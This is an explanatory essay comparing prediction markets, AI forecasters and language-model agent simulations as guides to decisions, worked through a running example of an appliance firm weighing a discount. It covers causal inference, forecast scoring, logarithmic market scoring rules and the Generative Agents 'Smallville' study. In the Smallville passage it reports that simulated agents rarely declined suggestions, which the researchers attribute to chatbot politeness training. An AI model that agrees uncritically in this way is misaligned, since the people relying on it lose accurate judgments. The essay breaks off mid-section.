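# Prediction markets and AI simulation as guides to decisions

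## Predicting an outcome and explaining how it comes about

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 62 cents, the chance of the event is about 62%. An AI simulation is a computer model in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, stand in for people. Its operators run it forward or question the simulated people to see what happens. A third option, the AI forecaster, is a language-model system that researches a question and states a probability without simulating a population.

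Someone making a decision usually wants a forecast and some idea of what would change it, but a method can be good at one and useless for the other.

### One discount, four questions

Take a firm that sells kitchen appliances. Its managers worry that sales will fall next year, and one of them proposes a discount to prevent it. They have at least four questions, which are easy to run together:

- Will sales fall next year?
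- In years when the firm offers a discount, how likely are sales to fall?
- If the firm cuts its price next year, how likely are sales to fall?
- By what steps would a discount keep sales up, or fail to?

The two questions about discounts can have very different answers, even though they sound alike. The answer to the question about discount years is a conditional probability, the chance of an outcome in cases where some other fact holds. If Y is a fall in sales and X is a discount, this is usually written P(Y | X), and an analyst can estimate it by counting cases in the firm's records. The answer to the question about cutting the price is P(Y | do X), the chance of a fall in sales when somebody makes the discount happen. The "do" is part of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causal reasoning. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains it as an ideal intervention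 that sets X to a chosen value, much as a randomized experiment would.

Suppose the firm has discounted mostly in years when a rival was undercutting it, and the rival caused most of the discounts and most of the falls in sales. Sales fell in most of the discount years, so P(Y | X) is high, but this does not show that discounts drive customers away. Confounding of this kind occurs when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and it makes the conditional probability misleading about causes. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) works through nearly the same case, in which unmeasured competitive pressure affects both price and sales volume. Under those conditions, the firm cannot determine the effect of price from sales records alone, however many years they cover. If nothing influences both the action and the outcome, P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do X).

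If the firm did record when the rival was active, it can compare discount years with full-price years separately for times with and without the rival, then average the two comparisons according to how common each situation is. Language models can learn to do this kind of calculation. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a fairly small model on causal problems. It got 93.5% of answers right on a standard test, against 55.4% for OpenAI's o3, a much better-known model from 2025. But their sample problem describes an imaginary world and includes an instruction to assume that no unmentioned factors exist. The managers can't safely assume this, because it is hard for them to know whether they have left out a rival.

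A causal effect is how much an outcome changes because an action is taken, all else being equal. If the chance that sales fall is 62% at the current price and 40% with the discount, the discount lowers it by 22 percentage points. *Simplifying Causality* (2022) defines an effect as the difference between two states, one observed and the other counterfactual. A counterfactual is what would have happened had something gone differently. If the firm discounts and sales hold up, the counterfactual question is whether they would have fallen without the discount. This is harder to answer than P(Y | do X), because it concerns this firm in this year, given everything learned since. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* notes that moving from association to intervention, and then from intervention to counterfactual, requires stronger assumptions or data at each step. Where these are too weak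 to determine a single number, the paper looks for an upper and a lower limit.

A mechanism is the chain of causes that produces an outcome, and two mechanisms can produce the same causal effect. For example, a discount on toasters might win new customers, or it might lead existing customers to buy this year the toaster they would have bought next year. First-year sales could be identical, but in the second case they come at the expense of next year's sales. Managers who know only the size of the effect on first-year sales cannot tell whether to repeat the discount.

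Knowing the mechanism matters most when the firm does something new. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) discusses programs that learn from recorded sequences how one state of the world leads to the next. The data constrains these programs only in situations it covers, so they get worse when a change of policy takes them outside it. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who taught a graduate seminar on forecasting in the autumn of 2026, thinks this is why people keep wanting more than predictions. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (2026), he explains that a mechanistic model lets its users play out circumstances that have not yet arisen. He also thinks that understanding a system quickly requires intervening in it to rule out explanations. For the appliance firm, this would mean trying the discount somewhere and watching who buys.

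### What goes in and what comes out

To help answer the managers' first question, a prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 if next year's audited sales come in below this year's. Traders buy and sell the contract based on what they know or believe, and their trades set its price. The standard argument for trusting that price is that information is scattered among many people, and the chance of profit gives them a reason to search for more of it and trade on it. A group of scholars including the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Shiller made this argument in a 2008 statement in *Science*. Recht (2026) quotes and criticizes the statement in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market*, arguing that the prices are not probabilities "in any reasonable sense". Morris (2026) is more favorable in *Everything you wanted to know about prediction markets, with Rajiv Sethi*. He reports from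 a conversation with Sethi, an economist, that market probabilities match the frequency of events well, but that markets offer no standard way to see how much weight each kind of information carried. If the contract's price were 62 cents, the managers would still have to guess whether traders were worried about the rival or about the housing market.

An AI simulation starts from descriptions of people, a situation and, if the user wants one, a change to that situation. The firm might create a thousand simulated respondents, each a language model told to answer as a shopper of a given age, income and household, and show them the toaster at two prices. The simulation produces a tally of purchases and the text of every answer or, in versions where the simulated people interact, an invented history. A preprint on *economic world models* describes the general form as a model that predicts the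 next states from a current state and an action. The user can therefore run the simulation twice from the same starting point, once with the discount and once without, and get an answer of the form P(Y | do X), though that answer may be wrong. Companies already sell such services. One is Simile, which *Simulating Humans at Scale*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, introduces as a lab "simulating human behavior and societies".

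An AI forecaster takes a question with a deadline and whatever documents it can find, and returns a probability, usually with a written argument. It can use the method recommended by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (Recht, 2026) describes this method as finding similar past cases, working out how often the event happened in them, and adjusting that rate up or down for new information. For the appliance firm, the system would look up how often sales fell at similar firms and adjust for news about the rival. The written argument may well describe a mechanism, but anyone who later grades the forecast will grade the probability.

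### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that sales will fall. If they fall, the difference is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. If they don't, the difference is 0.7 and the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

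Scoring forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.21 (0.09 seven times in ten, 0.49 the other three). Saying 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.25.

The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either result. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the events given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. But forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If sales fall at 30% of appliance firms each year, an analyst who tells every firm "30%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help any of them judge its own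 risk.

A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Recht's *Soothsayers* essay cites a 1990s result by Foster and Vohra that shows this, and a later family of algorithms called defensive forecasting. These algorithms record past errors and choose each new probability to correct for them. Recht concludes that understanding a system should let people predict it, but that they can also predict it without understanding it.

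He extends the point to scoring rules like Brier's, which he says a forecaster can satisfy without any model of the world. But this kind of record-keeping only guarantees a score about as good as the best of some set of comparison rules, and if those rules are all poor, the score will be too. A forecaster who beats strong competition year after year does have information, though it may only be about what tends to accompany falling sales. That is enough to score well but not to choose a price.

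Suppose the managers now ask for two forecasts, and receive a 62% chance that sales fall at the current price and a 40% chance that they fall with the discount. They offer the discount, and sales hold up. The 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, but the 62% forecast can never be scored because the firm did not keep its price. *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) states the general rule that the counterfactual outcome is always unobserved. The managers wanted to know how much the discount would reduce the risk of a fall. The forecasts imply a reduction of 22 percentage points, but only one of the two has been tested.

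Engineers can sometimes get around this by testing matching specimens under different conditions, as *Simplifying Causality* points out. A firm with 200 shops can do something similar by discounting in 100 of them, chosen at random, and comparing their revenue with that of the other 100. This tests a claim about the average effect, but it does not show what any one of the discounted shops would have sold at full price. A firm with a single national price cannot run the test.

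### Transparent boxes and black boxes

So people can judge whether to trust a forecast by its record, but they often need some other reason to trust a claim about what a discount would do. One possible reason is that they can look inside the model and check its parts. In an April 2026 post that Theory of Computing Report republished as *Purposeful Predictions*, Recht contrasts transparent boxes with black boxes. Engineers think of a simulation as a transparent box, in which the builder can say what each part is for. A flight simulator, for example, calculates an aircraft's path from equations for lift and drag. A black box is a function fitted to past inputs and outputs, with no causal explanation attached. An AI forecaster's number comes out of a black box in this sense. A market price is nearly as opaque to the person reading it, even though every trader had reasons for trading.

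In *Unreal Is Here* (2026), an earlier post republished by Theory of Computing Report, Recht admits that he still does not know where to draw the boundary between simulation and prediction. Transparent boxes often have opaque parts, such as the random numbers that replace the physics of a coin toss. They also make predictions. In *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*, Recht (2026) recounts how Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed to forecast the weather by measuring the state of the atmosphere and running a physical model forward. Anyone can check such a forecast the next day. Recht also counts language models as simulations of language, because their training makes the text they generate match the statistics of real text. Many readers objected that these models are too opaque to count. He takes this as a sign that people want a simulation to come with causes they can put into words.

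He finds a different test in a 1975 textbook by the industrial engineer Robert Shannon, who defines simulation as building a model of a real system and experimenting on the model. Under this test, whether something is a simulation depends on its purpose, and a forecast that compares no alternatives is not one. The thousand simulated shoppers count as a simulation, since the firm can change the price and run them again. But an AI forecaster that gives one probability with the discount and another without it also compares alternatives, even though it contains no shoppers to experiment on, so purpose alone does not seem to separate simulation from forecasting.

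The simulated shoppers are not fully transparent either. Their designer can say why there are a thousand of them, what each one earns and when the discount appears. But why a particular shopper decides to wait for a better offer depends on the inner workings of a language model, and any reason the model generates is more output from the same process, which may not show how the decision came about.

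How much this opacity matters depends on the question. In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) examine the practice of judging algorithms by their results on a shared task, and find that it does not suit a large class of prediction problems. It works well enough for predicting whether sales will fall next year, because anyone can later compare the forecast with the result. The discount question is more like the problem that Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) describe in epidemiology, where people change their behaviour in response to a policy and an accurate forecast is not necessarily useful for choosing among policies.

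Epidemiology also has the best-known case of a simulation that answered the "do" question directly. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated how many people in Britain would die from COVID-19 under three policies. *Into the Waves* (Recht, 2026) gives the estimates as 510,000 if the government did nothing, 250,000 under milder measures and 20,000 under a strict shutdown. The appliance managers want this kind of answer, with one number for each option. The model had more than 900 parameters, almost all of them unknown. Britain locked down, and far more than 20,000 people died. Nobody can check the estimate of 510,000 against an actual death toll, because the government did not follow the policy it assumed.

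A model can be wrong even when its assumptions are visible. Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, grants that simulation, unlike statistical prediction, lets us imagine a world that differs from the past, but warns that a single poor modelling choice can distort the whole result. His example is the engineer Jay Forrester, whose simulations of cities and then of the whole planet lay behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller that predicted collapse. Forrester published his feedback diagrams and argued that computer models made every assumption explicit. Recht says the collapse did not happen, though this judgment is somewhat premature because Forrester's own projection ran to 2071.

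## The case for prediction markets

Forrester's readers could study his assumptions, but someone who thought one of them was wrong could do little more than publish a criticism. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks the current estimate is wrong can bet against it and make money if they are right. Supporters think this brings in more knowledge than a single modeller could collect, without anyone having to decide beforehand whose knowledge matters.

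### Knowledge scattered among many people

The case for prediction markets began with an argument about ordinary prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a central board could plan an economy. He said the facts such a board would need never exist in one place, because many people each hold a few of them, often incomplete or contradictory. Much of this knowledge is mundane, such as knowing that a machine is idle or that a ship will sail half empty. Statistics capture it badly, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality.

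Hayek's example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Hardly any of them know which of these happened, and he thinks it significant that they don't need to know.

Prediction markets apply this idea to events. An appliance firm's supplier of heating elements may notice that toaster orders are shrinking, while a shop assistant sees customers walk past the display and a banker sees more late card payments. None of them could forecast the firm's sales alone, and its managers would not think to ask them. A contract on the firm's sales next year gives each of them a reason to trade on what they know.

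The economist Robin Hanson, who did much to design these markets and signed the 2008 statement in *Science* with Arrow and Shiller, compares them with conversation. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), he notes that people who keep telling each other their estimates don't end up agreeing, though in theory rational people should. Speculative markets, he finds, pool information remarkably well, even though most of the people in them would be wiser not to bet.

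Supporters also like that every bet ends in a public result. Traders who are usually wrong run out of money and stop affecting the price, while pundits can keep their columns despite being wrong for years. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* gives an example from June 2025, when President Trump was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear program. Many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect, while market prices implied a 58% chance of strikes that week. It later emerged that American bombers had been on their way. One case can't show much, particularly when the forecast was so close to even, but anybody could look up the price afterwards, which isn't true of most expert opinion.

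### How trades set a price

Most prediction markets match traders the way stock exchanges do, as Chen and Pennock explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010). The exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy the appliance contract is 60 cents and the best offer to sell is 64 cents. Observers usually take the midpoint, 62 cents, to mean a probability of 62%. If a buyer accepts the 64-cent offer, the buyer puts up 64 cents and the seller 36 cents, and whoever is right collects the dollar.

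Then a supplier that makes heating elements enters the market, believing that the chance of a fall in sales is 75%. Sellers are offering 100 contracts at 64 cents, 200 at 67 cents and 300 at 72 cents. The supplier buys all 600 for $414. By its estimate they are worth $450, so its expected profit is $36. The next seller wants 76 cents, so the supplier stops buying. Other traders notice the purchases and raise their bids, and the price climbs to about 75 cents even though the supplier has told no one about the orders.

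Prediction markets only work if people with information can find someone to trade with. Chen and Pennock describe the thin market problem, in which too few people trade for this to happen. In theory, if everyone is only after profit, nobody should trade at all, because a rational buyer would wonder what the seller knows. Real markets do have trades because some people trade for fun, out of overconfidence, or to insure themselves against a loss, and better-informed traders can expect to profit at their expense.

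Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a market in which people can trade without a second trader to take the other side. A sponsor who wants a forecast sets a starting probability and agrees to reward anyone who improves it. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the forecaster's stated probability and the result, much as the Brier score grades a forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score and accept the score for their own forecast.

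In the logarithmic version, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, multiplied by a number b that the sponsor chooses. Software usually presents this as a shop that always has shares to sell. If traders hold q₁ shares that pay $1 when sales fall and q₂ shares that pay $1 when they don't, the total that traders have paid in is the change since opening in

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

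and the current price of a share in a fall is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

With b = 100 and no shares sold, the price starts at 50%. A shop assistant who believes there is a 60% chance that sales will fall buys shares until the price reaches 60%. This moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, which takes 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. C rises from $69.3 to $91.6, so the shares cost about $22.3, or 55 cents each on average. If sales fall, the shares pay $40.5, for a profit of about $18.2. If sales hold up, the assistant loses the $22.3. Based on the 60% estimate, the assistant expects to make 0.6 × $18.2 − 0.4 × $22.3, or about $2.

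The shop assistant has no reason to exaggerate, because each share past 60% costs more than they think it is worth. Pushing on to 70% would turn the expected $2 profit into a small expected loss.

Then the supplier arrives and moves the price from 60% to 75%.

| | Price change | Shares bought | Cost | Result if sales fall | Result if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 50% to 60% | 40.5 | $22.3 | +$18.2 | −$22.3 |
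| Supplier | 60% to 75% | 69.3 | $47.0 | +$22.3 | −$47.0 |
| Sponsor | 50% to 75% | – | – | −$40.5 | +$69.3 |

The sponsor's cost depends only on the starting and final prices, however many people trade in between. With two possible outcomes and a starting price of 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln 2, here $69.3, and this happens only if traders push the price of the correct outcome all the way to 100%.

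Choosing b is "more art than science", according to Chen and Pennock. If b is too small, a few purchases move the price sharply, and if it is too large, even heavy trading hardly moves the price. b also sets the reward for knowing something. An expected profit of $2 won't pay for an afternoon of research. With b = 10,000, the same move from 50% to 60% would bring an expected $201, and the sponsor could lose up to about $6,900. A post on the forum LessWrong, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, concludes that b should reflect how important the question is.

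The incentive to be honest holds for someone who trades once, but a person who can trade repeatedly might first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

### What a manager can learn from a price

The appliance managers could read a market price as a probability and watch how it changes with news. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, traders on Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges, put a 19% chance on the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year. The price had dropped to 5% by the start of June, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports.

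Comparing related contracts can give a probability that no single contract provides. Polymarket traders gave a 3% chance that a quantum computer would work out the private key to an existing Bitcoin address by the end of 2026, and a 16% chance by the end of 2027. The difference implies a 13% chance that this would first happen in 2027. Hanson shows that a sponsor of logarithmic markets on several events can extend them to every combination of those events without raising the maximum expected payout, although this can require a great deal of computation.

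A market price does not show why people bet as they did. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage suspected that anxiety left over from COVID-19 was affecting the hantavirus bets. If so, the 19% partly reflected public anxiety. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets, warned in the same article that a price may reflect short-term sentiment or merely the contract's wording.

Defenders answer that a decision-maker often needs only the number, as Hayek's manufacturers needed only the price of tin. They are right about many decisions. Managers deciding how many toasters to stock, or whether to arrange a loan in case of a bad year, can act on a probability of 62% without knowing what worries the traders. Businesses already use contracts this way to hedge, by betting on an event that would hurt their other business. The bet pays the same whatever caused the event. *Institutional trading on Kalshi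 jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that an environmental hedge fund used a contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances in April 2026. The broker, John Conlon, described the trades his firm had arranged up to then as genuine hedges.

But the comparison with tin is limited. When tin becomes more expensive, a manufacturer should use less of it whatever the cause, because the manufacturer has to pay the higher price. The right response to a 62% chance of falling sales depends on why sales might fall. If the rival is the cause, a discount might help. If fewer people are moving house, a discount may just lose the company money. So the probability is often enough to prepare for a fall in sales, but it is much less useful for preventing one.

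### Whose belief is 62%?

A more technical objection is to reading a price as a probability at all. The economist Charles Manski raised it in 2006, as Maresca (2026) recounts in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*. Suppose traders disagree, have equal budgets, and each stake everything on the side they think is the better bet. At a price of 62 cents, 62% of the money in each contract comes from people betting that sales will fall and 38% from people betting that they won't. Because budgets are equal, 62% of the traders must think the chance of a fall is above 62%, but the price doesn't show how far above. If they are all nearly certain of a fall and the others put the chance only slightly below 62%, the average belief is about 86%. If they put it only slightly above 62% and the others are nearly certain sales won't fall, the average is about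 38%.

The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders are more cautious than this. If a given percentage gain in wealth is worth the same to traders however rich they are, they bet less when the price is close to their own estimate, and the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth. Two traders with equal funds who believe 50% and 74% produce a price of 62%. If the more optimistic trader has three times as much money, the price is 68%.

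The reply is convincing about what traders believe on average, but the managers care more about how likely sales are to fall. A budget-weighted average of beliefs can be a good guide to that if people who are right tend to end up with more of the money, and only the record of past prices can show whether they do. Manski's argument is still a good reason not to treat 62% as meaningfully different from 58%.

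### Thin trading, manipulation and insiders

When few people trade, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell can be so wide that the midpoint means very little. With Hanson's kind of subsidy, the software always quotes a price, but the subsidy can't supply information that nobody has looked for.

Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. If the rival wanted the appliance managers to panic, it might push the price in the b = 100 market from 60% to 90%. Someone who still believed the probability was 60% could then expect to earn about $31 by pushing the price back, far more than the $2 the shop assistant could expect for bringing new information. Defenders of prediction markets argue that such profits should attract people who check suspicious prices, so a manipulator may end up paying to make the market more accurate.

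This defence depends on somebody noticing the push in time and having the money to respond. The push costs the rival at most $139, which is trivial if it frightens managers into raising their prices. The defence is much stronger in a large market with many watchful traders than in a small one that matters a great deal to somebody outside it.

Complaints about insider trading have become more prominent as the exchanges have grown. In October 2025, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado placed hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. In *Mantic Monday*, a column on his blog, the writer Scott Alexander gives the usual defense, that insider trading is bad for other traders but should only make prices more accurate, which is good for everyone who wants information.

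Yet those other traders are the ones who pay for the information. If they expect to lose to insiders they may leave, and the market gets thinner. They have put up with a lot so far. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports a survey whose result is in its title, and trading kept growing after it came out. A different weakness seems to me^

 more important for planning: an insider's bet often arrives only hours before the news, when it is too late to change a decision. An insider with power over the outcome may even choose the outcome to suit the bet.

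### Settlement terms and distant dates

A contract can pay out only on something a referee can check. This forces traders to be precise, but the event they bet on may not be the one the decision-maker cares about. Kalshi, the other of the two largest exchanges, priced its own hantavirus contract at 7% when Polymarket's stood at 5%. Kalshi's would pay out if the World Health Organization declared an international public-health emergency, and Polymarket's if it declared a pandemic. Neither was a direct bet on how many people would fall ill. The appliance firm would face the same problem. If its contract defined "sales" as revenue, a price rise could keep the figure up while the firm sold fewer toasters.

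Disputes arise when a market's wording does not cover what happened. Alexander's impression is that the exchanges have handled these about as well as they could. Even so, traders have to forecast the referee's ruling as well as the event, and the price reflects both forecasts.

Distant questions have a different problem, which Maresca illustrates with a contract that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1. The expected profit is 10 cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, the same 50 cents might earn more in shares or bonds, so a sensible trader doesn't buy the contract and its price stays too low.

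The neglect also pulls prices towards 50%. If a contract costs 20 cents, someone who thinks it is underpriced by two cents can expect a 10% return, while someone who thinks it is overpriced by two cents has to put up 80 cents and can expect a return of only 2.5%. People who would push a low price up therefore have more reason to tie up their money than people who would push it down. In 2013, Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an earlier exchange.

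Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Too few long contracts had settled by early 2026 to show whether this helped, so Maresca tested it on simulated traders run by language models. They traded contracts lasting four days or two years, with and without interest, and had the same information in each case. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

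The direction of the result is plausible, since interest reduces the cost that causes the problem. The sizes of the effects are less certain, because other experiments have found language models to be more rational traders than people, and because the exchanges pay about as much interest as a savings account, which may not tempt someone who would otherwise buy shares.

### A large industry with few useful questions

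Prediction markets are now large. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in Kalshi, put the industry's total trading volume at $123.6 billion for October 2026 (Basis Desk, *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume*, 2026). Investors valued Kalshi at $40 billion that month, up from $22 billion in May (*Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation*, 2026).

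The trading totals count each contract at the $1 it might pay, even if the buyer paid five cents. Traders actually paid $22.7 billion in October, or about 18 cents per contract, and only $3.1 billion was at stake in unsettled contracts. Long-shot bets inflate the totals. Parlays, which pay only if several things all happen, accounted for about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion traded on Kalshi in the third quarter, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

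Sport accounts for most prediction-market trading. In the 30 days to November 20, sports and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%, Chernikova reports. Even the midterm elections drew only $2.7 billion over the whole cycle (Radde 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). In 2008, Arrow, Shiller and their co-signatories had asked American regulators to allow small, non-profit markets on economically meaningful events, with a limit of perhaps $2,000 a year for each person, and they expected sport to be left out.

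Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish offered an explanation in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2024. Savers have no reason to buy contracts that on average return nothing, and gamblers prefer quick, exciting bets to a two-year wait for an economic statistic. Without money to win from savers and gamblers, professional traders stay away too. The boom since then fits this account rather well. Gamblers came, mostly to bet on sport, and professionals followed. Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some institutions now trade against small traders' habits, such as paying too much for long shots.

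Alexander predicted that large, lightly regulated markets on world events would revolutionize society. Such markets now exist, and he writes that he doesn't "feel revolutionized", though he does not think their prices are bad.

A sponsor could pay for markets on questions that gamblers ignore, but anyone can read a public price for free, so each potential sponsor has a reason to wait for another to pay. If the appliance firm subsidized a market on its toaster sales, its rival would see the forecast at the same time. The firm could restrict the market to its own employees, but then the banker and the maker of heating elements could not trade.

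## The case for AI simulation

Even a market hidden from the rival would leave the appliance managers without advice. Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist who co-founded Simile, makes this his main argument for simulation in Latent Space's *Simulation*, a 2026 podcast interview. He says that hearing sales will tank in two quarters doesn't help managers, because they want to know what to do now to avoid it. He grants that prediction is useful to someone trying to beat the stock market, but he thinks most decision-makers would rather shape the future.

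Forecasts help managers prepare for a bad year, but to prevent one, managers need to know what effects their own actions would have.

### Steps nobody would guess

Park wants users to give a simulation a goal and get back each step towards it, including steps that look wrong at first. His favourite illustration comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scientists with a working model of society try to shorten 30,000 years of chaos to 1,000. Their plan begins with their own exile to the edge of the galaxy.

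Park's business example is a car company that wants to know how to advertise a new electric model so that the share price goes up. Suppose the electric car sells well, but the advertisements also change how people see the company's other cars, and total sales fall. Managers who tracked only the electric car would call the campaign a success. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies have no way to test for such effects today. That is an exaggeration, because the company could run the campaign in a few regions first and count all the cars it sells there. But a regional trial is slow and expensive, and it shows competitors the campaign.

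One of the podcast's hosts asked when anybody would need this, since a politician already knows that a scandal will hurt. Park answered that people are bad at judging how large an effect will be, even when its direction looks obvious afterwards.

Percy Liang, another of Simile's founders, makes the claim in Judea Pearl's terms in *Simulation*. He writes that simulators are causal models, so they can answer questions about interventions and even counterfactuals, and that they leave "a complete auditable trace". He contrasts them with predictive models, which he says can recommend an action but can't explain it. This is more an ambition than a product, since Liang's own list of unsolved problems includes faithful models of people, efficient large-scale runs and calibrated probabilities.

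A simulator also doesn't find a plan by itself. It simulates what follows from an action, so somebody has to propose the actions and run each one. If the appliance firm has ten options every quarter, there are 10,000 possible plans for a year, and running each plan 100 times takes a million runs. A language model could propose promising plans, and Simile already uses general-purpose models to draw up its research plans. But a strange first step will only be tested if a person or a program proposes it.

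Park's hopes rest on an older kind of simulation, the agent-based model, which follows many individual actors who obey stated rules. Jay Forrester's models instead tracked totals, such as the world's population. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling filled a grid with red and blue dots. If too many of a dot's neighbours were of the other colour, it moved somewhere else at random. Each move left the dot's old neighbours of the same colour with one fewer match, which could cause one of them to move too. The colours separated even when the rule allowed every dot to stay in a fairly mixed neighbourhood.

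Park says the model showed that a slight preference could produce segregation, which people had assumed came from open racism. Hardly anyone would have guessed this mechanism, though the model does not show that mild preferences divided any particular city. Park thinks researchers gradually stopped using such models because coloured dots are a poor description of people, and that language models can now supply a better one.

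### A party in Smallville

The best-known early attempt is the work of Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They built a small town called Smallville and filled it with 25 agents, each starting from a paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances. A version of ChatGPT generated what the agents did and said. (Verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here, as the paper points out.)

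A language model on its own did this badly. When the researchers gave it the background of a student named Klaus and asked what he should do at a given time, it had him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. So they added software around the model for memory, retrieval, reflection and planning.

The memory stream is a list, in plain English, of everything an agent has observed or done. It soon grows too long to give the model every time, so a retrieval program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency starts high and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10, such as 2 for tidying a room and 8 for asking a crush on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three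 together, and gives the model as many of the top-scoring memories as will fit.

Suppose a simulated shopper sees the appliance firm's toaster on sale. Its memories might score like this:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total | Total if importance counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old toaster burned the bread this morning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Lost a job last month | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
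| Brushed teeth an hour ago | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If there is room for only one memory, the shopper recalls the burnt toast on seeing the sale and probably buys. Doubling the weight on importance would put the lost job first, and the shopper would probably walk on. Park and colleagues weighted all three scores equally, which is reasonable, but they could have chosen other weights.

Reflection turns memories into general conclusions. Two or three times a day, when the importance ratings of recent events totalled more than 150, the software prompted the model to list questions that the agent's latest 100 records could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and prompted the model to draw conclusions and cite the records that supported them. Without reflection, Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he passed most often, but with reflection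 he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Planning kept agents from eating lunch three times. Each morning, the model outlined an agent's day in five to eight parts, then divided those into hour-long blocks and then into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day went on, the software gave the model a description of what the agent could see, and the model chose whether the agent should keep to the plan or react.

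The researchers then gave Isabella, who runs the café, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They left the rest to the simulation. Isabella invited customers and friends, and Maria helped decorate and asked Klaus to come with her. After two simulated days, 12 agents besides Isabella had heard about the party, and the researchers found the conversation in which each had learned of it. Five of the 12 came. Of the other seven, three had other commitments, and four said they were interested when asked but had made no plan to go.

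Park told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that Isabella came up with the party herself, but according to the paper, the researchers gave her the idea. So the simulation showed how news of a party might spread, but not that a café owner would decide to hold one.

The researchers asked 100 people to rank the agents' answers by how believable they were. The full system came first, ahead of versions with parts removed and ahead of answers that human workers had written in character. But believable behaviour can still be wrong. Some agents walked into shops after closing time, and others entered a one-person bathroom while someone was using it. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading. The researchers attribute this to the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative. For a firm selling toasters, this last fault is the most serious, because simulated shoppers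 who dislike saying no would make any product look like a success.

### Interviews, purchases and experiments

After working on believability, Park's group tested the accuracy of its simulations in a study of about 1,000 Americans. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the simulated versions matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Each simulation was a digital twin, a simulated respondent built from data about one real person. Simile now makes digital twins commercially, and Park sorts the data used to build them into three kinds.

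In its interviews, Simile asks people to tell the story of their lives, including childhood memories and difficult decisions, because such details are informative in ways that are hard to foresee. It is also training an interviewing program to learn as much as possible about a person in the least time.

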